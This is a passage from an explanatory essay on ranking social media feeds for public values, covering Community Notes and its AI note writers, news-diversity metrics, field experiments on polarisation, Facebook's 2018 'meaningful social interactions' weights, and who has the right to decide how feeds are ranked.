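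Many notes go unpublished only because they have too few ratings. Of 529,847 notes that passed every other test in X's core model but scored below 0.40, Laprevotte found that about a third had good enough ratings and just needed more of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. He proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger, on eight measures, than the evidence behind several notes X has already published. When he replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 additional notes. For the notes that X also published, it did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner.

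How Community Notes are written has changed more than how they are rated. X let outside AI programs propose notes in September 2025, and over the following year the number of notes shown per day rose by 86%. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no human had proposed one. Volunteers still decide which notes appear. To save them time, the company's AI writer deletes its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

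An older study, covering January 2021 to January 2025, found that published notes appeared 26 hours after the post on average. By then, most people who would ever see the post had already seen it. AI writers have probably shortened the wait, since X's program is usually first to propose a note on posts where it competes with other writers. But they can't shorten the time raters take to agree.

### Truth and approval

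People on both sides can approve of something false. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this, giving the example of a prejudice against a minority that some people on the left and the right share. Suppose that 90% of raters like a note that misrepresents a minority, and the 10% who belong to that minority reject it. If both groups are spread evenly between left and right, the viewpoint term explains none of their disagreement. With enough ratings, the note's general helpfulness is then about 0.9, so X would show it.

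*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) replies that a correction is useful only if it changes minds. Professional fact-checks may be accurate and still fail to persuade, whereas under bridging, readers say directly whether a correction helped them. This is a good argument for preferring one true note to another, but it doesn't show that approved notes are true. Some other evidence on that point is reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The same may not hold for subjects on which doctors can't check the answer.

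Community Notes more often withholds true notes than publishes false ones. In June 2026 a rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated his rivals' totals about 60 seconds before his. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either rival. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one notes debunked it, citing sources such as the county's results page. None of the 60 appeared, though nearly all had plenty of ratings.

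DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, concludes that a party determined to believe something can veto a basic correction. The same rule also blocked the eight notes that defended the rumour. But readers can't tell whether a post has no note because raters deadlocked or because nobody found anything wrong. The problem extended beyond Los Angeles. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, examined posts with false claims about the November midterms and found notes on only 13, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). It reported that 93.1% of false claims went unflagged. DiResta has since built an AI note writer, and in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) she reports that well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often don't appear.

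She recommends keeping both systems, because notes persuade some people who distrust professional fact-checkers, and fact-checkers provide many of the sources that notes cite. That seems right, and bridging is limited on its own because it is better at choosing between accurate corrections than at deciding whether a correction is accurate.

### Which divide, and who gets left out

Bridging also depends on which disagreement the software detects. X gives each rater a single viewpoint number. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model on 212.9 million ratings and found that using two numbers per rater predicted unseen ratings better, while adding a third helped little. The first number tracks left-right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press.

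Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. In the one-number model, this last group looks like unpopular notes with no particular slant, although people at one end of the second scale find them helpful. Switching to two numbers wouldn't by itself get them published, because their general helpfulness stays low. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should show such notes at all.

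The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, worries about Community Notes in countries where politics, religion, language and caste all divide people. A model that places raters on a single scale learns whichever split best explains their ratings. An expert told the Board that this split could turn out to be raters' feelings about a particular football star. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board warns that harmful notes might then pass because majority groups approve of them, despite minorities' objections.

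Bridging can also leave out large groups. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example with 12 people in two groups of six, where a platform has to pick three of five comments. At least four people in the first group approve of comment 1, and at least four in the second approve of comment 2, but neither comment has any support in the other group. Comments 3, 4 and 5 each have one supporter in each group, the same two people every time. The lowest approval rate in either group is zero for comments 1 and 2 and one in six for the rest, so bridging picks comments 3, 4 and 5, and ten of the 12 people see nothing they approve of.

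The paper's remedy is a rule of proportional fairness. With three places and 12 people, at least one of any four people who approve of the same comment should see a comment they approve of. In the example, the platform must therefore include comments 1 and 2, which leaves one place for a bridging comment, and at least ten people then see something they like. But *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), which studies votes on how to spend public money, cites earlier proofs that no rule can guarantee high levels of both bridging and proportional fairness in every case. It examines whether a given set of ballots allows both, which is a more useful question for a platform with a particular feed to fill.

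Dissenters have a further complaint about Community Notes, which is that the filter that keeps out careless and malicious raters also removes people who are often outvoted and sometimes right. In the 2022 version, the software discarded raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. Together with a test of the notes people had written, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. Some protection is necessary, since simulations cited by Laprevotte suggest that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they dislike.

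The objection is more serious for a whole feed than for notes. Social movements often begin with claims that most people reject, and some critics cited by Ovadya and Thorburn regard even destructive conflict as a driver of change. Under bridging, a post arguing for an unpopular reform would rank low for the same reason as an insult, because neither would win approval across divides. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that ranking by engagement already shapes political conflict and rarely faces such scrutiny. They also treat bridging as one signal among several, so a platform could give it a modest weight and leave room for minority causes.

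Even then, approval doesn't measure importance. If 65% of each camp approves of a flood warning and 90% of each camp likes a friend's photo, bridging puts the photo first. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly warn that bridging might mostly promote cat videos. Bridging could still push an angry political post down the feed, though it would take experiments to tell whether that changes how users feel about one another.

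### Four democracies, four targets

Diversity has a longer history in media policy than agreement across divides. Showing people a range of views also sounds less contentious than scoring each post, but which range to show depends on what the feed is for. Natali Helberger, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, set out four answers in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), each based on a different theory of democracy.

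A liberal recommender helps people pursue their own interests, so it gives them what they want to read. A participatory one gives everybody the news they need to take part in public life, in a form they will read. A deliberative one presents competing arguments on the same issues, calmly and on equal terms. A critical one gives space to people whom the mainstream media ignore, even if this makes readers angry.

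Sanne Vrijenhoek and co-authors turned these theories into five measures in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020):

- calibration: how closely a feed matches the reader's own tastes;
- fragmentation: how much different readers' feeds differ;
- activation: how emotionally charged the items are;
- representation: how the feed divides its space between viewpoints;
- alternative voices: how much space goes to people from minority or marginalised groups.

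The four theories disagree about what the values should be.

| Theory | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | High | No target | No target |
| Participatory | Low | Medium | In proportion to society |
| Deliberative | Low | Low | Equal space for each view |
| Critical | No target | High | More space for smaller groups |

In 2022 Vrijenhoek and others put the measures on a common scale in a framework called RADio. Each measure compares two distributions, such as the viewpoints in a feed and the viewpoints in a chosen target. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) notes that the original measures didn't account for an item's position. RADio can give more weight to items near the top, so a platform gains less by placing the minority view at the bottom of the feed.

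One common way to compare two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is a viewpoint's share of the feed, *q* its share of the target and *m* the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where Σ means adding up over all the viewpoints. The result is 0 if the feed matches the target exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose 60% of a town wants to build a flood wall, 30% wants to restore the marshes upstream and 10% wants to move the houses. The participatory target for articles on the subject is then 60/30/10, and the deliberative target is a third for each view. For the critical target, suppose each view gets space in inverse proportion to its support, or about 11/22/67. The table gives the divergence of three possible feeds from each target, ignoring where articles appear in the feed.

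| Feed (wall/marshes/moving) | From the participatory target | From the deliberative target | From the critical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 33/33/33 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 11/22/67 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |

Each feed is perfect by one standard and falls short by the other two. Changing the first feed into the second makes it more deliberative and less participatory, and the formula can't show whether that is an improvement. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses RADio to test a method for gathering varied candidate articles, notes that a score is not inherently "good" or "bad".

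Diversity metrics with the same name can also make different comparisons. *Democratizing News Recommenders* measures representation against the stock of available articles rather than against society. If nine articles in ten favour the wall because the local paper does, a feed that copies the paper gets a perfect score of 0, although four residents in ten disagree. The same study calculates "alternative voices" from how far the framing of articles departs from what the reader has read before, not from how often people from minority groups get to speak. A company could therefore report excellent diversity figures that are not very informative.

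Diversity measures avoid judging whether an article is good, but someone still has to list the views and decide which one each article supports. An article that favours the wall now and the marshes later could be counted under either view, and a fourth view that nobody listed would have no protected share.

### What public broadcasters do

Public service media are broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the public, so they have more reason than most companies to choose a theory of democracy and apply it. The BBC's royal charter requires it to act in the public interest and to inform, educate and entertain all audiences with impartial output. Its video service, iPlayer, and its audio service, Sounds, use both ranking algorithms and editors' selections. For Sounds, the BBC's own data scientists built a recommender to replace an outside supplier's, and editorial rules limit what the new model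 may recommend.

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Inform, Educate, Entertain… and Recommend?*, a study based largely on interviews with staff at the BBC and other European public broadcasters. Staff broadly agreed on values such as diversity, independence and universal service, but found it much harder to turn those values into objectives for a recommender. They still relied heavily on engagement to judge whether a new version was better, and experiments with other objectives were mostly small. The institute recommended that broadcasters define public service value for the digital age, involve the public in doing so, and share research and tools.

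The BBC has since committed itself further to personalisation. In March 2025 it announced a new news department for growth, innovation and AI, partly to offer more tailored news to people under 25. A liberal recommender would also tailor news to each person. By participatory and deliberative standards this has a drawback, because the more people's news differs, the less they have in common to discuss. The charter's duty to serve all audiences supports arguments both for and against personalisation.

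Public service media organisations in the Netherlands also share a legal mission but have no shared definition of diversity. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), researchers interviewed practitioners at three of them about their recommenders. The practitioners differed greatly on why diversity mattered and which features of the recommendations should vary. A broadcaster might use "diversity" to mean a range of genres, opinions or people on screen, and a feed can easily have one without the others. The study concludes that a standard definition is unlikely and that organisations should explain clearly what diversity means in their own systems.

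This advice is sensible for a broadcaster whose editor can answer a regulator's questions. It is less adequate for a global platform, which could choose a definition that its feed already meets.

### When balance is false

A target of equal space for each view assumes that each view deserves it. If the third group in the town believed that the river can't flood, instead of wanting to move the houses, the deliberative target would give a third of the coverage to a claim that any hydrologist could refute. In 2018 the BBC told its staff that it had got coverage of climate change wrong too often, and that impartiality didn't require them to include people who deny that it is happening.

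The usual reply is that diversity should apply to disputes about what to do but not to established facts. The BBC's rules call for "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality suited to the subject, so editors may treat a settled question as settled. Under a similar rule, a feed could give equal space to proposals for the wall, the marshes and moving the houses, but none to the claim that the river is harmless.

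Bridging has its own version of false balance. In a dispute about a vote count, it gives both camps equal power to block a note, even when the county's records support only one of them. X could exempt such claims from the need for agreement and check them against official results, as platforms did in 2020, but it would then be judging content again, which Community Notes was meant to avoid.

The line between facts and policy is also hard to draw. An engineer may say that the marshes can't hold enough water to protect the town, and a campaigner may reply that this depends on how much farmland the council is willing to flood. If an editor classifies the engineer's statement as fact, the case for the marshes loses most of its third of the feed.

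## What happened when feeds were ranked for public values?

A feed can score well on bridging or diversity without changing its readers. Testing whether a new ranking changes people requires a randomised experiment on real feeds, and for years only the platforms could run one. Researchers now do this without the platform's cooperation by using browser extensions, small programs that volunteers install on their computers. The extension intercepts a feed before it appears on the screen and sends it to the researchers' server, which returns it in a different order.

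### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, had 9,386 participants and tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Three of the rankings came from a competition judged by a panel of experts. The organisers chose the other two, which use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study.

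The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a US presidential election. Three of the rankings started about a month late. By the last survey, in January, participants had used their new feeds for roughly three to four months. The control group had the same extension, but the server returned their posts in the original order. About 45% of the people who installed the extension aren't in the final sample, mostly because they removed it within a week. The new rankings can't have caused these removals, because nobody's feed changed in the first two weeks. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though dropout was similar in every group.

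| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break party stereotypes, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California | Not significant |
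| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

The researchers had announced in advance that they would also judge the five rankings together. These are the combined results.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
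| Gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |

The rankings had no significant effect on most of the ten main outcomes, including well-being, political knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much the other side supports violence.

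The fall in polarisation is small. If people's scores followed a bell curve, it would move the average person past about one in a hundred others. It is only just statistically significant, and a study with ten main outcomes has a fair chance of producing one such result by luck. The result is more believable because all five rankings pointed in the same direction and an earlier experiment on X found something similar. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Both changes count as progress on the index, but someone who values party loyalty might accept only the first as progress.

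The differences between the five rankings are too uncertain to say which works best. Diverse Approval, which comes closest to the bridging idea of rewarding posts that both sides approve of, had no significant effect on polarisation and was the only ranking that appeared to reduce time on X. That is a little disappointing for advocates of bridging, but the test may not have been fair. Instead of having Republicans and Democrats rate the posts, the team had GPT-4o-mini guess what an average member of each party would think, and didn't check its guesses systematically.

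Add News came closest to a public-service feed. Its designers meant it to make people better informed, but it appears to have made them less hostile instead. In each survey, participants saw five recent headlines, two of them altered, and were asked which events had really happened. Those with extra news did no better than the others. The test was crude, since it had only five questions about top stories and many people would have heard the answers on television. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that residents will learn more about their town just because a platform moves local posts up the feed.

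Add News also lowered people's reported experience of the platforms the most, by 0.068 standard deviations, followed by Challenging Stereotypes at 0.064. The experience index combines questions about whether users had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought bad for the world. Stray and colleagues don't know why it fell. Possible reasons are that news is often unpleasant and that both rankings added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The team adds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that they never had a round of user testing. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarisation by about as much as Add News did, without a significant fall in reported experience.

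The increase in time on X is some evidence against the argument that companies can't afford such changes. If X's own ranking already held people's attention as well as any ranking could, no other order could have increased that time. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the result may not carry over to X as a whole. But it does show that a platform can't assume its current feed is the most engaging one.

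### Demoting hostility on X

The experiment on X that found a similar effect was shorter and more targeted. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an early version of a 2025 *Science* article, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied to real feeds the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used on a mock feed. A language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment began.

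In summer 2024 the researchers ran two parallel experiments with a total of 1,256 people. One moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The other added flagged posts that suited the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants used their ordinary feeds for three days and the altered feeds for seven, then rated the other party from 0 to 100.

| Feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
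|---|---|---|
| Fewer flagged posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More flagged posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more persuasive because opposite changes to the feed moved people in opposite directions. Demoting the posts also reduced people's anger by about 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by about 4 while they were scrolling, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

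Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with these 2.11, but the two figures measure different things. The figure from X covers only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points are the change in the gap between the two parties, and part of that change came from people cooling towards their own party.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, a result that advocates of such rankings often cite, but it is weak evidence that engagement was unaffected. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. The experiment was too small to tell these differences from chance, but a company would want to know whether reposts had really fallen by more than a third.

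### A feed with fewer extreme users

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can choose posts from the whole network instead of reordering those a company has already selected. William Brady of Northwestern University and his co-authors used Bluesky for an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, which they reported in *Nature* in 2026. They gave each of 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third demoted very prolific accounts, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

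According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), ranking Bluesky posts by engagement raised the moral outrage people saw by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with chronological order. People with the engagement feed came to see other users as more hostile to the opposing party and became worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. A redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

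According to a published summary of the *Nature* report, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the redesigned feed did not significantly change animosity. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations, about seven times what the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found, so they would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as that one. Meta's 2020 experiments could barely have detected it either. The null results are therefore compatible with the positive ones. Re-ranking one person's feed may reduce their hostility slightly, but a large reduction is unlikely.

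The summary also reports that 5% of participants produced 75% of all engagement with toxic posts. Reducing the influence of a few very active users may calm a feed more than scoring everyone's posts for civility. But that policy would also reduce the influence of a very active local campaigner, and it may work differently on other platforms because Bluesky's users lean left.

### A calmer feed and a lonelier user

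Despite these results, removing hostile posts may harm the person reading. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension hid every post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The posts below moved up to fill the space. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the control groups. The share of people above the usual threshold for moderate symptoms had risen by 12 percentage points.

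Loneliness offers the likeliest explanation, since it rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post from a friend still tells the reader what the friend is thinking and quarrelling about. Hiding it removes some of the hostility from the reader's day and some of the company too. Several details fit this account:

- The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts.
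- It was clear among heavy users of Facebook and X, but close to zero among heavy users of Reddit, where people gather around topics instead of friends.
- Democrats and Republicans both got worse, and independents hardly did. Most of the political posts that the extension hid, where the researchers could identify a side, came from the user's own.

People also thought less well of themselves relative to others, perhaps because they had fewer badly behaved strangers to compare themselves with.

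A single surprising result from 664 people should be replicated before a platform acts on it, but the study's design answers some obvious objections. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no effect on mental health, so gaps in the feed don't explain the result. Symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the first follow-up survey, and they rose both during an election period and outside one. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with a much larger sample, found no effect on well-being, even though one of its rankings moved toxic posts down. The results may differ because users can still scroll to a demoted post but not a hidden one, or because the Challenge's general questions about mood are less sensitive than a clinical scale.

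If the harm is real, it is more than five times as large as the reduction in polarisation, measured in standard deviations. The two aren't directly comparable, but whoever sets the weights would still have to compare them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose avoiding some of the conflict by labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or by treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions. Users' mental health is also only one of the interests at stake. The same researchers point out that hostile posts harm people other than the reader, and that cutting the supply of online hate has reduced violence offline.

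### What creators do when the whole feed changes

The four experiments each changed what a few hundred or a few thousand people saw. Politicians, newspapers and comedians had no reason to post differently, because almost everyone in their audience still had the old feed. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, they would notice within weeks and have a reason to adapt.

Commentators on social media research increasingly regard ranking's effect on what people post as larger than its direct effect on readers. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone, including people whose own beliefs never change. The political scientist Kevin Munger suggests on his blog that the audience's feedback to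 producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Both argue for this effect without measuring it, and it is hard to test because a changed supply of posts also reaches the control group.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which exposure acts as a kind of wage. The platform motivates less able creators with exposure alone and more able creators with both exposure and money. Some categories of content can disappear because nobody finds them worth producing. By the same logic, if a feed gave more weight to local information, someone who makes cookery videos might stop making them.

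Creators respond to the score that stands in for a public value, since they can't see the value itself, and this makes the score subject to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. People now usually state the law more simply, as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. At first, a post that gets many long comments may be one that friends are discussing. Once long comments bring exposure, people will look for the easiest way to get them, which may be to insult somebody.

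The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance from its rankings after finding that it mostly measured the length of a comment. If a platform had used the classifier in a live feed, it would have encouraged users to write longer comments, whether or not they were more nuanced.

### "Meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ran something like this experiment on its whole user base in 2018. That January, it announced that it would rank the News Feed, its main feed, to bring about more "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained in a post quoted by Nieman Lab (2018) that watching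 video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience". He cited research that passive use was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

Facebook also had a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. More conversation between friends seemed good for both users and the business.

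Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes what they did. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to see which made people post more. The result was a points system:

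| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Comment, message or reshare with at least about five different words | 30 |

Facebook then reduced the total if the people involved weren't close, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. The ranking favoured posts likely to earn many points.

These weights were chosen with far more thought than most, and they had a stated public purpose. But as far as the documents show, the surveys asked about kinds of interaction, not the content of posts or comments. A kind comment to a bereaved friend and a furious reply to a stranger could each earn 30 points before the adjustment for closeness. Many users also said they placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a sentence attached counted as much as a comment.

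The change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments had been long enough to count, they would have earned 480,000 points, or 144,000 if all were between strangers. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

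Facebook's own researchers found much the same. A memo in November 2018 showed that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. In another memo, researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 two researchers reported on conversations with political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the feed.

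The new ranking promoted divisive posts straight away because they already attracted more comments than other posts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds an immediate, very large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds. Creators can't have adapted that quickly. The change filtered out many non-political posts from Pages, the accounts of businesses and organisations, while political ones tended to survive because people argue about them. Parties and publishers then changed what they produced to suit the ranking, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A short test of the new ranking on a sample of users would have missed this second effect.

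The evidence for that second effect is mostly what interested parties told Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had reason to object to the new ranking whatever it rewarded, and a party accused of negative campaigning may be glad to blame an algorithm. Politics was also changing for other reasons. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't address whether the ranking made parties nastier. Parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data on comments and clicks showed that the incentive existed, which makes their accounts more credible.

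Creators don't always respond to a ranking change by posting more or less. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) found that 40 American news organisations kept their posting frequency broadly stable while Facebook was demoting news. A newsroom that already produces articles loses little by continuing to share them. The parties complained about tone, which is easier to change than output.

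Facebook found the problem early but was slow to fix it. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had been through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020 the company changed how it ranked civic and health posts, and stopped counting the interactions they were likely to produce further down such a chain. When staff proposed extending this to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an internal account of the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI, or meaningful social interactions, as a measure for the sake of users' well-being, but a material drop in it would now be enough to stop a change meant to protect users.

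The weight on the "angry" reaction fell from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in late 2020, to zero. Staff had been undecided between zero and 0.5, and according to the document recording the decision, they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

### Would the effects grow?

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. Stray and colleagues respond that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year on the 100-point scale, so a 1.5-point reduction would undo two and a half years of the rise. Measured in standard deviations, though, the same experiment would undo only about one year of it. Either way, the benefit to any one user would be modest, but a platform can provide it to all its users at once for little money and keep it going. One-off remedies such as a conversation or a video reduce polarisation by 5.4 points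 on average, but the effect tends to wear off.

The organisers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also reach phones, which the extension didn't. People who are less polarised also share less polarising material, so their friends would see less of it. The organisers expect creators to change what they post, too.

Recruits had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of a person's use that the ranking covers, ranking their phone feeds too could multiply the effect by roughly 3.3 at most, to about 0.09 standard deviations or 5 points. That would be worth having but would still leave most of the past rise in place. A longer experiment probably wouldn't add much, because Stray and colleagues think their participants had largely finished adjusting by the end.

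Any larger effect would have to come from users influencing one another and from creators. Such feedback can be powerful. In Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's model in *Ranking for engagement*, users' behaviour and the ranking reinforce each other, and giving extra weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation. A ranking that favours constructive posts could in principle start a similar loop with better results.

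The history of the meaningful social interactions metric is the best evidence that creators respond to a ranking, and equally good evidence that they respond to the score rather than the intention behind it. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cite earlier observations of such responses in their favour, but their experiment tested classifiers that nobody was trying to fool. On a live platform, consultants would soon learn which phrases a model scores as compassion or curiosity, and a politician could put the usual attack in a moving personal story. Creators' responses, which the experiment did not capture, could therefore make the true effect larger or smaller than the measured one, or reverse it. The outcome probably depends on how easily someone can earn the score without providing what it is meant to measure. Five-word comments, for example, were very easy to provoke. Approval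 from users who normally disagree with each other is harder to fake than a language model's estimate of it, which is a reason to prefer real ratings even though they are slower to collect.

The measured effects on individual users are too small to justify re-ranking feeds worldwide just to reduce polarisation, but they don't prove the case against it. A better test would change the ranking for everyone in some countries or language communities and not in others, for a year or more. Researchers would need to compare what politicians and publishers post in each group, as well as how readers feel, and periodically ask new human raters whether highly scored posts still deserve their scores. Platforms could run such a test. By September 2018, according to Metz, Facebook was already using a different balance of interactions and video in 11 countries, though for commercial reasons.

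The upcoming tests are weaker. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth to offer feeds ranked for public values to users of Bluesky and related apps. But the people who choose these feeds will differ from those who don't, and most politicians will still write with larger platforms in mind. In September 2026, Australia's government moved to make chronological feeds the default. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests other countries may treat this as a trial. It could show how creators behave when a whole country's feeds change at once, but chronological feeds reward frequent posting rather than any public value.

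## Who has the right to decide: companies, users or citizens' panels?

Re-ranking a whole country's feeds, even as an experiment, would change what millions of people see without asking them first. Meta, X and TikTok can do this, and in effect they do it whenever they release new ranking weights. But the power to decide for other people doesn't give a company the right to do so, and that right is what most philosophers mean by legitimacy. A company could lack legitimacy even if its ranking worked well.

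### Standards for a legitimate decision

In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that people can still break a law despite the threat of a penalty, whereas a platform carries the messages between people, so it can make an action impossible or a person almost invisible. Lazar calls this governing, which he defines as deciding, putting into practice and enforcing a community's norms. He thinks anyone who governs has to answer three questions: what they use the power for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to it.

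Good results don't settle who has the right to decide. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar imagines an AI system that runs all public communication, serves everyone's interests and shares the benefits fairly. People could still ask who gave it the right to decide what counts as fair. Under a benevolent but unaccountable ruler, they have no protection if the ruler changes its mind, they aren't the ruler's equals, and they have no part in making the rules they live by.

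One reply is that only results matter. Someone whose cellar is about to flood doesn't care who put the warning at the top of the feed, and some philosophers hold that the right to rule belongs to whoever would rule best. Lazar accepts that emergencies can sometimes justify unaccountable power. At other times, the reply works only if people agree on what ruling well means. They may agree that a flood warning should come first, but a company that ranks council news above jokes and family photos is taking a side on something reasonable people dispute.

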